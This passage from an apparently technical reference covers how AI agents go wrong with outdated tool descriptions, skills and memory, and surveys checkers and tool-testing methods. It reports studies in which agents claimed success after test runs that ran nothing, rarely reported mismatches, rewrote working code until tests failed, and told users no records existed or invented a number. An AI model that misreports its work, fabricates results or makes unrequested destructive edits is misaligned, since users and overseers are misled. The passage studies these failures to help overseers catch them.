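| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a code file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a line when their task led them to it. Nearly every agent ran the outdated test command because every fix ended with running the tests, but no task required the file whose location was wrong. In 12 of 20 runs, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the bug report named the correct module. Correcting a line was more reliable than deleting it, because after a deletion some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

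The system often reported no error when the outdated test command failed. The folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. But the agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported that program's success instead. The output still contained a message that no tests had run, unless the agent had hidden it. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

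Agents nevertheless fixed the bug in almost every run, so an overseer who looked only at success rates would have seen no problem. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run with the outdated test command, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch. No agent edited the file or proposed correcting it, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

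#### Following the file over the code

To test a more direct conflict, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` versus a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

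Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text planted in a web page can't redirect an agent. The same training leads a model to give an outdated description in the file more authority than the code.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. With this sentence added, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all tests passed. This doesn't prove the explanation, since any model that follows instructions well might obey the sentence. The rule also works only when the code is right and the agent can read it. Xu and Wu did not test the nearest equivalent for a hosted tool, which would be an instruction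 to trust the current tool description over older notes.

### Saved skills and memory

Skills are harder to check because one skill may contain dozens of claims in text, scripts and examples. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, wrote skills for 57 software projects and then moved to later releases. They kept only the 105 releases that made part of a skill wrong, so the study doesn't show how often new releases make skills outdated. The median set of skills contained 92 outdated lines.

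Six models received the skills and the full list of code changes, with instructions to remove or revise what was no longer true. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average F1 score of 69.7%, and the weakest model scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed or removed the largest share of outdated lines, 74.6%, but on average only 55.7% of the lines it touched were ones that the release had clearly made wrong. Telling the models which files to edit raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%. An overseer who asks an agent to update its own skills should therefore expect it to miss some errors and change some correct lines.

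Deleting every old skill would avoid those errors but give up the benefit that updated skills can provide. In a smaller test by Duan and colleagues, current skills raised the quality of GPT-5.4's work from 5.9 to 8.7 out of 10. Access to the source code helped about as much but used five times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

A more selective approach is to check only what each skill assumes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, which extracts testable assumptions about services, packages and settings from a skill and checks whether they still hold. Changes that no skill depends on therefore don't trigger an alert. In a test on 49 real skills, 86% of the drift it reported was genuine, though this figure doesn't measure how much drift it missed. The survey *SoK* found that current systems largely lack proactive drift detection.

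Memory can be worse still, because the agent writes it and may never record when or why. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes how systems turn records of single events into general rules and repeatedly summarize older notes, losing detail each time. "This call worked on 3 May with version 2.1" might become "use this call", without the date and version needed to test the rule. Du warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing.

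The same tool change can also affect two users of one agent differently. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a statistics service that once accepted `correlation(x,y)` begins to require a method as well. An agent with no stored notes may recover after one failed call. If another user's agent has the old call in its memory and in a skill for writing reports, the error could return in several tasks. Qian and colleagues use this case to argue for new benchmarks and did not measure the effect, but it implies that each user's memory and skills need their own inventory.

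### A worked inventory

Suppose the library changes `count_records` on 1 September so that `language` takes three-letter codes, such as "pol" for Polish. The schema still declares `language` only as a string, and the server ignores any value it doesn't recognize. A search for the tool's name finds five copies.

| Copy | Date | Owner | Source | Value for Polish | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
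| Tool description in the harness | 2 September | Tool's developer | Server | "pol" | Fetch it again and compare the text |
| System prompt | March | Library's IT staff | Old documentation | "pl" | Compare the value with the current description |
| Example call in AGENTS.md | January | Project team | A call that once worked | "Polish" | Run the example with and without the filter |
| Skill for the monthly report | June | Agent | The example in AGENTS.md | "Polish" | Search the script for the call and compare its value |
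| Memory note | July | Agent | A successful call | "polish" | Check whether the note is older than the change |

The last four copies disagree with the current description. Their dates make them suspect, but only calling the tool can show which value works. An overseer could count astronomy books with no language filter and then with each of the four values. If "pol" returns 212 and the other three return 9,480, the same as no filter, the server is ignoring those three. These five calls carry little risk because they only read the catalog.

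For a new question from a librarian, the agent will probably use "pl". Xu and Wu's results suggest that instructions usually take precedence, and they cite earlier work in which coding agents followed rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions. For the monthly report, the agent will more likely run the skill as written and send "Polish". In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Sonnet copied the entire outdated test command in 35 of 40 runs. The librarian gets 9,480 with either value.

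The overseer can check what the model would do from training alone by starting a test session without the written guidance and seeing which value it chooses. If the parameter is defined only as a string, "Polish" is a likely guess. It is safer to replace the incorrect lines with "pol" than to delete them, because the agent could keep making the same mistake without them.

Scripts can do some of this searching. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes a simple check that tests whether every file path named in an instruction file still exists in the repository. A similar script could look for retired parameter names and values. It would miss a memory note such as "write languages in lowercase when searching the catalog", which never names the tool, so someone still has to read the notes.

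## Comparing a tool's description with its source code

Even an up-to-date description of a tool can be wrong. When the overseer can read the tool's source code, as with most in-house and open-source tools, comparing it with the description will often reveal the error.

### Comments that contradict code

Programmers had this problem long before there were agents. The comments they write to explain their code often go out of date because no test fails when a comment is wrong. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) turned comments about locks and about which functions may call which into rules that a program could check. Locks stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. *iComment* compared these rules with the code of Linux, Mozilla and two other large projects and found 60 real contradictions, but 38.8% of its reports were false alarms.

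*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) runs the code as well as reading it. It looks for comments about how a Java function handles null values, such as "must not be null", then makes random calls to check whether the function raises the error the comment implies. It found 29 contradictions in seven projects. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen and Bui, 2025) uses a language model to compare an old comment with a new code change, represented as a sequence of replacements, deletions and additions. This can catch an outdated comment when a developer changes the code.

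A contradiction between a description and its code doesn't show which one is wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues classed 33 of their 60 cases as bugs in the code and 27 as bad comments. When developers fixed five of the cases from @tComment, they changed the comment in four and the code in one. The library could also change either one if the description of `count_records` is "match all the filters" but the code counts records that match any of them. Until someone decides which to change, the agent needs a description of what the code does now.

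### Defining the mismatch

Shi and colleagues give a formal definition of what they call description-code inconsistency. A tool consists of a description D, which includes its name and schema, and code C. Φ_claim is the functionality that D conveys, and Φ_act is the functionality that C carries out. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the disclosed and actual effects on the tool's surroundings, such as files it writes or data it sends elsewhere. The tool is inconsistent if

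Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Under the first condition, a description may neither leave out a function nor add one that the code lacks. The second condition requires the developer to disclose every effect, but a warning about an effect that never happens doesn't count as an inconsistency.

Shi and colleagues divide these failures into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for effects. The table is based on their examples.

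| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches for files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
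| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | Also gives every user full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

They found real tools with similar problems. One was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up currency exchange rates. Another was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. A third was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it sent the file to an outside service.

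Taken literally, the first condition would rule out almost every short description, since code always contains more detail than a sentence can. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, avoided this by putting coarse descriptions in a separate category. If a skill's description is "read local files and produce a summary report" and the code saves the report in a particular folder, the description is coarse but not wrong. Among 4,556 agent skills that contained code, they classed 24.3% as having coarse descriptions and 9.4% as inconsistent. They counted only security-relevant behavior that went beyond the description, so neither figure would reflect functions that a description claims but the code lacks.

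### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to check tools in bulk. It first finds where a server's code registers each tool and takes the description from there. Python developers often don't write a separate description, so the server uses the explanatory comment at the top of the tool's function instead. If that comment is also missing, the agent gets the tool without a description, as happened with 2,170 of the 19,200 tools in the study.

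DCIChecker then gathers the code. A tool's main function may be only a few lines that call other functions, so DCIChecker follows calls to the project's own functions to a depth of three. It also lists calls that could have side effects, such as network requests, file changes and reads of environment variables, which often hold passwords. Where possible, it includes the arguments of these calls, so a web address written into the code stays visible.

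A depth of three seems to be enough for a project's own code, since only 4.7% of the calls at that depth led to more of that code. But 43.3% led to outside libraries, whose code DCIChecker doesn't collect, so it could miss a mismatch that arises there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the description and the code under two separate prompts, one for identifying consistent pairs and the other for identifying inconsistent ones. Both prompts list the seven subtypes and require a label with reasons. If the two labels match, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts the result. Otherwise, the model receives both sets of reasons in a third prompt and arbitrates. Its instructions include checking whether an alleged inconsistency is significant or "a trivial nitpick".

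#### The effect of the question

Shi and colleagues compared the two questions on 400 real pairs, 197 of which people had judged inconsistent. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent pairs that the model flagged. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Pairs flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
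|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about consistency | 97 | 93 | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Asks about inconsistency | 250 | 197 | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The same model, reading the same code, missed more than half of the mismatches when the prompt asked about consistency. So "Does this description match the code?" is probably the weaker question for an overseer to ask.

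A test with artificial errors would have hidden most of this weakness. Shi and colleagues also had a language model create mismatches for 280 pairs, and a person chose the best version of each. The question about consistency had a recall of 91.79% on these artificial mismatches, which suggests that real ones are much easier to overlook.

The two prompts gave different labels for 153 of the 400 real pairs, so the final result depends heavily on arbitration. The question about inconsistency caught all 197 mismatches, so the five missing from the last row were dismissed during arbitration. An overseer with only a few tools could skip arbitration and read the disputed cases personally.

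### How common the mismatches are

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both a description and code to compare, or 11.2%. The 9.93% given earlier is lower because its total includes tools without a description. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 775 of the 2,214 servers, or 35%. All of the servers were written in Python.

Overclaimed functions were the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The four function subtypes together made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe features they intend to build.

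The cases were also concentrated. Just 183 servers, each with three or more flagged tools, accounted for 60.3% of them. On servers with several flagged tools, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype. If one tool on a server overclaims, it makes sense to check the others for the same error first.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different measurement. Its program, MCPDiFF, uses a language model to list the features in a server's code and those in its README and similar files. The program converts both lists to vectors, which are strings of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates how much of the code's functionality the files cover. Of 10,240 servers, about 13% had a match below 80%.

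MCPDiFF is designed to find hidden behavior, so it ignores overclaimed features. It also relies on files written largely for people. A feature missing from the README could still be described accurately in the tool description, and the model would then not be misled. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published method and tested it on artificial mismatches, it caught 38 of 40 data leaks but only 11 of 40 overclaimed functions. The similarity between the 13% and 11.2% figures is therefore not evidence that either is correct.

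A server's popularity is a poor guide to the accuracy of its description. Li, Ma and colleagues found that descriptions fully matched the code for 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, but for only 29.1% of servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Larger projects may have more features to leave out of their descriptions. The worst mismatches were rarer among servers with ten or more stars, though.

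### How many mismatches the checker misses

The recall of 97.46% overstates DCIChecker's recall on the whole collection because Shi and colleagues sampled 200 pairs that it had flagged and 200 that it had not. In the full collection, unflagged pairs outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so each missed case in the sample represents far more pairs than each caught case does.

The correction in the next table is this reference's own calculation. It assumes that Shi and colleagues drew both halves of the sample at random and that their human labels are right.

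| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the full collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Pairs that people checked | 200 | 200 |
| Real mismatches among those | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Estimated mismatches in the full collection | 1,831 | 378 |

Recall is then 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged pairs that are mismatched is 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts recall between about 68% and 94%. The estimated total of 2,209 mismatches would be 13% of the tools checked, somewhat more than DCIChecker flagged. About one in 40 descriptions that pass the check is still wrong, which may be a more useful figure for an overseer.

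The same correction shows why the question about inconsistency is not enough for a large collection, despite its perfect recall in the sample. It produced 53 false alarms, at least 45 of them in the unflagged half, because the flagged half contained only eight consistent pairs. At that rate, the full collection would produce more than 3,400 false alarms and about 2,200 real mismatches, a precision below 40%, which an overseer might accept with only 20 tools to check.

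He et al. avoided the sampling problem by having two people review all 4,556 skills without seeing the results of their checker, SkillScope. The reviewers found 428 inconsistent skills. SkillScope caught 413 of them, a recall of 96.5%, and wrongly flagged another 74. This recall can't be compared directly with the 83%, because SkillScope looks only for undisclosed security-relevant behavior. About half of the skills it caught used a password or access key and sent it to an outside service without disclosing this.

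SkillScope's accuracy depends heavily on the code that the model reads. The program searches for known types of calls and gives the model a map of how data moves between them. In 14 of the 15 missed cases, the search had not recognized the relevant code, for example because the skill contacted a service through the vendor's own software library. But the model did worse when it received only the description and all the raw code. On 300 skills with 38 real inconsistencies, GPT-5 found 31 and raised 16 false alarms this way. With the map and a list of security-relevant behaviors, it found 36 and raised five false alarms.

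### Which mismatches cause failures

A mismatch in the code may never affect an agent's work. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agent skills in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. They found at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub. This is far more than He and colleagues' 9.4%, but it includes conflicts between two documents and between a skill and the system it runs on.

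They then built 49 tasks, each based on one real inconsistency, and gave them to three models with either the original skill or a repaired version. The repair raised the average share of checks passed by 13.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.5 for Qwen3.6-35B and 2.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models read the skills about equally often, so the difference came from what they did after reading them. DeepSeek acted on the error and failed in 12% of its runs, compared with 30% for Haiku.

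Overclaimed functions caused the most failures, accounting for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent failed because it followed an error. When the documentation and the code directly contradicted each other, agents still produced the right result in 13 of 18 runs. The tasks were designed to trigger the errors, so these numbers don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Agents may do worse with hosted tools than with skills, because they can't open a hosted tool's code to find out what went wrong, as they often can with a skill.

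Overclaimed functions were the most common subtype in Shi and colleagues' data and the most harmful in Fan and colleagues' tests, but MCPDiFF and SkillScope don't check for them. An overseer who runs only security checks could therefore miss the errors most likely to spoil an answer.

Repairs also need testing. In 103 of Fan and colleagues' 441 paired runs, the agent failed the relevant check with both versions of the skill. In 28 of those, it scored lower with the repaired version, by an average of 38 points. Removing one error had apparently led the agent to go wrong in a different way.

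### When reading the code is not enough

Many tools are thin wrappers around a company's online service. The wrapper for a people-search service might correctly forward a filter for company size, which the vendor's server then discards. The overseer can read the wrapper but not the vendor's code. If the vendor accepts only certain values and lists them only in its prose documentation, even a careful reading of the wrapper would not reveal the restriction.

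A tool's behavior can also depend on data or systems outside its code. For example, the library's database migration could change what the `language` filter counts without changing the code of `count_records`. DCIChecker would compare the same description with the same code before and after the migration, and give the same result. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that code's behavior can depend on the conditions in which it runs.

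The code that the overseer reads may not be the code that runs. A company may publish a new release while its server still runs an old one, or fix a bug on the server and forget to update the public copy. A dishonest developer could publish harmless code and run something else, or change the tool after the overseer has approved it. If the tool runs on the overseer's own machines, the overseer can install exactly the version that someone has checked. If the tool is hosted, the overseer usually has to judge it by how it responds to calls.

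## Testing a running tool with trial calls

An overseer who can't read a hosted tool's code can still call the tool and study its responses. Judging those responses is often hard, however, because the overseer may not know the right answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Many testing methods avoid it by checking only the form of a response, so they miss most silent failures.

### Contract tests

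Programmers often test their code against a stand-in that returns prepared responses in place of an outside service. The stand-in can go out of date. *Contract Test* (2011), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends making the same calls to the real service from time to time and checking that its responses still match the prepared ones. Running this check once a day is usually enough.

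An overseer could build these tests for an agent from calls in transcripts of past successful runs. The tests would cover undocumented behavior that the agent relies on, such as a filter that ignores capitalization. Pact's *Introduction*, the documentation of a widely used testing program, calls its version of this approach "contract by example". Each test has one concrete request and the expected response, and the tests cover only behavior that some caller uses.

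A contract test usually checks only the format, because the data in a live service changes all the time. Both 212 and 9,480 are integers, so either would pass. To test the number, the overseer has to control the data. Suppose a test copy of the catalog contains three astronomy books in Polish and five in German. The right count is 3, and a tool that drops the language filter returns 8. If the catalog record for one of the Polish books is in English, the test also catches a filter that has switched to the language of the record, because the count would be off by one.

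Pact's documentation advises against using Pact on public services, partly because their vendors rarely let outsiders add test data. It also warns about services that forward requests to another system without validating them. These services return a success response whatever the request contains, so the response doesn't show that the second system could process the request. Many agent tools are thin wrappers that work this way.

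*MCPGuard* (2026) reports that MCP's official test framework runs clients and servers through set scenarios and checks their observable behavior. These scenarios test the protocol, so a server could pass them all even if one of its tools counts the wrong books.

### Fuzzing from the schema

In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of inputs and watches for failures, so nobody has to think of each call in advance. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) describes RESTler, a fuzzer for web services. RESTler reads a service's machine-readable specification and works out which calls depend on others. To read a post on a blog service, for example, it needs the post's ID, so it creates a post first. It fills in other fields from short lists of values, such as 0, 1 and −10 for an integer, then extends the sequences of calls that worked. RESTler found new bugs in GitLab, but the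 2018 version counted only "500" responses, which indicate an internal server error, as bugs, so it could not detect silent failures.

*Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) presents Schemathesis, which tests web APIs by sending both valid and subtly invalid requests. It reports a failure if a response doesn't fit the schema, if the server accepts an invalid request, or if an item is still readable after being deleted. In a comparison of eight fuzzers on 16 services, Schemathesis often found considerably more defects than the next-best fuzzer.

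The check on invalid requests can expose some silent failures. If the schema of `count_records` listed every accepted language, Schemathesis could send "Klingon" and report an error when the server returned 9,480. But if the schema only requires a string, "Klingon" is valid and the server doesn't have to reject it. Schemathesis also cannot detect a wrong count for a valid language. A person still has to judge the failures it reports, because Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo found that real schemas often permit inputs the service was never meant to handle.

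Researchers have tried to add semantic checks. *SATORI* (2025) uses a language model to infer the conditions a response should satisfy, based on the names and descriptions of its fields. *MASTOR* (2026) targets faults such as wrong changes to stored data, which often cause no visible error. It derives its checks from source code, so it can't be used on a service whose code is unavailable.

### ToolFuzz

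Ordinary fuzzers don't show how an agent would use a tool, and a random string that crashes the tool may never come up in real work. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the tool and the agent together in two ways.

ToolFuzz finds crashes by looking for arguments that make the tool raise an error. A language model then writes a natural request that would lead to those arguments, and an agent tries to fulfill it. One map-search tool, for example, failed on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its description.

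To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz words the same request in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". If the tool's description is good, the agent should turn these into the same call and get the same result. In this example, one wording returned ten shops and three others returned none. ToolFuzz also has a language model answer the request without the tool. It flags a request only if the calls differ, the results differ and the agent's answer doesn't match the model's.

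On 32 public tools, this second method flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. Milev and colleagues checked the flagged requests by hand and found that 534, or 46%, were false alarms. ToolFuzz wrongly flagged at least 28% of the agent's correct answers, which is the share if the agent answered every unflagged request correctly. In simpler methods, where GPT-4o wrote the test requests and a model judged the answers, over 90% of flags were false alarms.

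Many of the real failures occurred because the tool's description left out information. In one test, the agent had to use a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, to find papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology. The agent added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, but the tool's description didn't mention it. After Milev and colleagues added it, the agent wrote a correct query. They also had a model rewrite the description of a command-line tool using the failures that ToolFuzz had found, which raised the success rate on file-management tasks from 21.5% to 30.4%. When the model rewrote the description without using those failures, the success rate rose to 25.4%.

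ToolFuzz misses consistent errors. If every wording leads the agent to ask for "Polish" and the server always drops the filter, both the calls and the results match. Comparing the result with the other model's answer can't expose the error, because ToolFuzz raises a flag only when all three checks fail. That model also has no access to the contents of a private catalog.

### Comparing related calls

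Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, doesn't require the tester to know the correct answer. The tester makes one call, makes a second call with a systematic change, and checks whether the two results have the expected relationship, called a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of squaring a number. A tester who doesn't know the square still knows that negating the number should leave the square unchanged.

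*Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura Rueda, Parejo Maestre and colleagues, 2017) identifies six patterns that many of these relations follow in web services. The examples in the table are for a tool that lists catalog records and assume that each record has exactly one language.

| Pattern | Change between calls | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Sort by title instead of date | The same records, in any order |
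| Equality | Write the same filters in a different order | The same records, in the same order |
| Subset | Add a language filter | No records that were absent before |
| Disjoint | Change the language from Polish to German | No records in common |
| Complete | Make one call for each language | Together, all the records from the unfiltered call |
| Difference | Add a record to the catalog | The same list plus the new record |

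Segura Rueda and colleagues found 60 such relations in Spotify's and YouTube's services. More than 4,700 automated tests of these relations revealed 11 problems, and the services' developers or other users confirmed ten of the problems.

The choice of relation determines what a test can catch. If the server ignores the language filter, the filtered and unfiltered lists are identical, which satisfies the subset relation. But the lists for Polish and German are also identical, which violates the disjoint relation. If the filter now matches the cataloger's language, the tool passes both tests, because that property also divides the catalog into separate groups. A violation shows that something is wrong, provided the relation should hold, but a tool that is consistently wrong can still pass.

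Someone also has to think of the relations. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (Khan, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMeta, a program that uses language models to derive them from a service's specification and write the test code. One example test creates a pet record with the status "available", changes the status to "sold" and reads the record again. It checks that the pet's ID is the same and that the status has changed, but not that the new status is "sold", so a tool that stored some other status would pass. An overseer who uses generated tests should read what they assert.

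### How SilentProbe works

SilentProbe, the method Li and colleagues used on the people-search service, applies this idea to filters. Its designers credit the underlying comparison to Segura Rueda and colleagues, but they added a way to generate the test calls automatically from a schema, using mistakes a language model might make.

For each parameter, SilentProbe makes a base call that omits it, a call with a valid value and one or more altered calls. The alterations include synonyms, different capitalization, another number format and a misspelled parameter name. SilentProbe then compares the number of results and the identities of the first five.

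| Response to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An explicit rejection | Honest error |
| The same as for the valid value | The server understood the alteration |
| Empty, although the valid value found something | Silent empty |
| The same as for the base call | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the server gave the value another meaning |

In the people-search example, the base call searches for vice presidents without specifying a company size and finds 160,884 people. Adding the valid size range "51,200" reduces the count to 28,417, so the filter works. With "51-200", the count returns to 160,884, which is a silent drop. To test the seniority parameter, SilentProbe keeps the valid range and replaces "vp" with "vice_president". The count falls from 28,417 to 0, which is a silent empty.

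#### Ruling out other explanations

Results can differ for reasons unrelated to the altered value. A live database can change between calls. One query found 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042. Li and colleagues therefore made each base call twice and allowed for the variation they saw. They excluded all 37 altered calls to five services because the base calls to those services were too unstable. They had previously scored 17 of the 37 as silent coercion, which shows how easily a tester without this control could mistake noise for a fault.

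Li and colleagues also excluded inert parameters, for which the valid value returned the same results as the base call. If every vice president in the database worked in the United States, adding a filter for that country would change nothing, and a dropped filter would look the same as a working one. Of 135 parameters, they excluded 42 as inert and another 22 because the server rejected the supposedly valid value, leaving 71.

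Excluding inert parameters probably hides some real faults, since a filter that the server always ignores also looks inert. For example, if the first fault in `count_records` is that the server drops the language filter for every value, SilentProbe would discard the parameter instead of reporting it. An overseer should test such parameters by trying several values on a large set of results. If "Polish", "German" and "Icelandic" all return 9,480, the server is almost certainly ignoring the filter. The same test on a small set proves little. Li and colleagues examined nine free-text parameters that seemed to be always ignored and considered only two cases conclusive. Those two each had more than 246 million results, while the other seven had between 2 and 50.

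Rate limits can also cause testing errors. One vendor returned the same code for rapid calls as for invalid requests, so a tester who sent calls too quickly would have recorded valid requests as invalid. Li and colleagues spaced out their calls and repeated each rejected one, since an invalid request should be rejected again.

SilentProbe can't detect a change in the meaning of valid values, such as the switch to the cataloger's language. It also misses what Li and colleagues call a semantic downgrade. In one example, models requested "used" cars because the documentation omitted the code for certified pre-owned ones. The server carried out the call as written, so only someone who knew the user's request could see the mistake.

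### Which parameters fail silently

Li and colleagues suspected that silent failures depend on where developers write a parameter's accepted values. A program can enforce a constraint in the schema, but a constraint in the text description only helps if the caller reads and follows it. In their audit of 721,320 parameters, only 15.2% had a machine-checkable constraint, and only 7.5% had a list of allowed values. About 40% of the documents contained at least one constraint that appeared in the text but not in the schema. However, only 0.3% of parameters were found to have a list of accepted values given only in the text, though the search was conservative and may have missed some.

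In the live test, they scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The servers correctly interpreted 47 of them. Of the rest, none of the 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable constraint failed silently, but 44 of the 61 calls (72%) that broke a constraint stated only in prose did.

This contrast is less informative about vendors than it looks, because every call went through a gateway, Monid, which compares requests with the schema before forwarding them. The gateway raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The result shows that a validator catches violations of the schema's constraints, but not that vendors enforce the allowed values they list. An agent that calls a vendor directly might still get a silent failure. The harness could provide the same protection as the gateway by checking each call against the schema before sending it.

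The 44 silent failures are better evidence about vendors because those requests reached them. But the calls were not independent. The paper's breakdown by vendor lists 64 silent failures, 35 of them from three vendors, and its totals don't match the paper's main figures. Using the breakdown's totals would raise the share for prose-only constraints from 72% to 78% and leave the share for machine-checkable ones at zero. The sample also covers only cheap, read-only services available through the gateway.

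Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that runs Monid, and that company benefits from a finding that validation works. The whole campaign, including language model use, cost less than $8, so an independent group could easily repeat it with other services and without the gateway.

#### What agents did with these parameters

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks with the live services. One parameter, a person's department, had 18 known accepted values, but its description gave only one example, "executive". The service accepted "hr" and "it" but returned nothing for "human_resources" or "security". In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a value the service didn't recognize. After the researchers added the accepted values to the schema, this happened in 0 of 89 attempts.

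The size of this effect comes from one parameter and from tasks designed to trigger the failure. Each of these tasks named a department whose obvious label the service did not accept, so the 88 failures don't mean that every search by department would fail. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed the accepted values in full, the models made only 9 errors in 178 attempts, so a schema change could fix little. Li and colleagues also showed the models only three of the service's 20 parameters. When the models were shown all 20, two of them always filled in fields whose values they couldn't have known.

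Two other vendors produced no silent empties in 355 calls. One had a language parameter with no documented values, but the models correctly used standard codes such as "en" and "fr". The other was the car-listing service, where models used only the documented values and got the wrong cars. Adding the full list of values to that service's schema reduced this error from 23 of 179 attempts to 0 of 176. Undocumented values therefore seem to cause silent empties mainly when models can't guess them.

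Retrying rarely helps in that situation. Of 94 complete runs that ended with no results, agents tried again in 11, or 12%, and none found the missing records. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but never tried "it". Another dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 results. Li and colleagues treat the 12% as the rate at which agents detected the failure, but more than half of the final answers expressed some doubt. In 41% of the runs, the agent still told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a number.

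### Comparing a tool with another route to the same data

Comparing calls to the same tool can't reveal some errors, but the overseer may be able to find them by checking the tool's answer against another source. If the library's public website shows 212 Polish astronomy books and `count_records` returns 187, at least one count is wrong, unless they cover different collections. This comparison could reveal the migrated language filter, provided the website doesn't use the same filter.

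Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, used such comparisons to test 15 biological databases that agents reach through the ToolUniverse platform. A language model first read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs, and proposed places where information might get lost. An agent then ran test queries, repeating each with different inputs, and two of the researchers checked the outcomes using the databases' websites and direct calls to the underlying services.

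They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 arose in the database's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper that connected it to the agent. In one case, the interface gave no organism for a metabolic model, though the database's website displayed it. In another, a limit on the number of results led the agent to present a partial list as complete.

The 91 cases don't show how often tools fail, because Singh and colleagues looked only where they already suspected a problem. They also counted features that the website offers and the agent's tool lacks, so their definition of silent failure is broader than a wrong answer to a valid call. Still, many of the failures came from the service behind the wrapper, and someone who read only the wrapper's code would miss them.

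### Tools that write, pay or send

A trial call does little harm with a search tool but may move money with a payment tool. In *Request validation*, Geewax (2021) makes the same distinction for web services generally, writing that a programmer can find out what a safe operation does by trying it, but that this doesn't work for unsafe ones.

The tester must first find out what effects the tool can have. Labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether repeating a call has any further effect. Under MCP's defaults, a tool without labels is treated as one that may write, destroy data and act again on each repeated call. The same assumption is sensible for a tool whose labels come from an untrusted server.

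Some services offer a dry run, in which the server checks a request without carrying it out. Under Google's *Change validation*, a guideline for designers of web services, a dry run should return the same response as the real request. VRPlatform's *Dry Run Mode* describes a stricter version for a service that records transactions. The server processes the request as it would a real write, then reverses the change in the database. The server also rejects dry-run requests for operations that don't support them.

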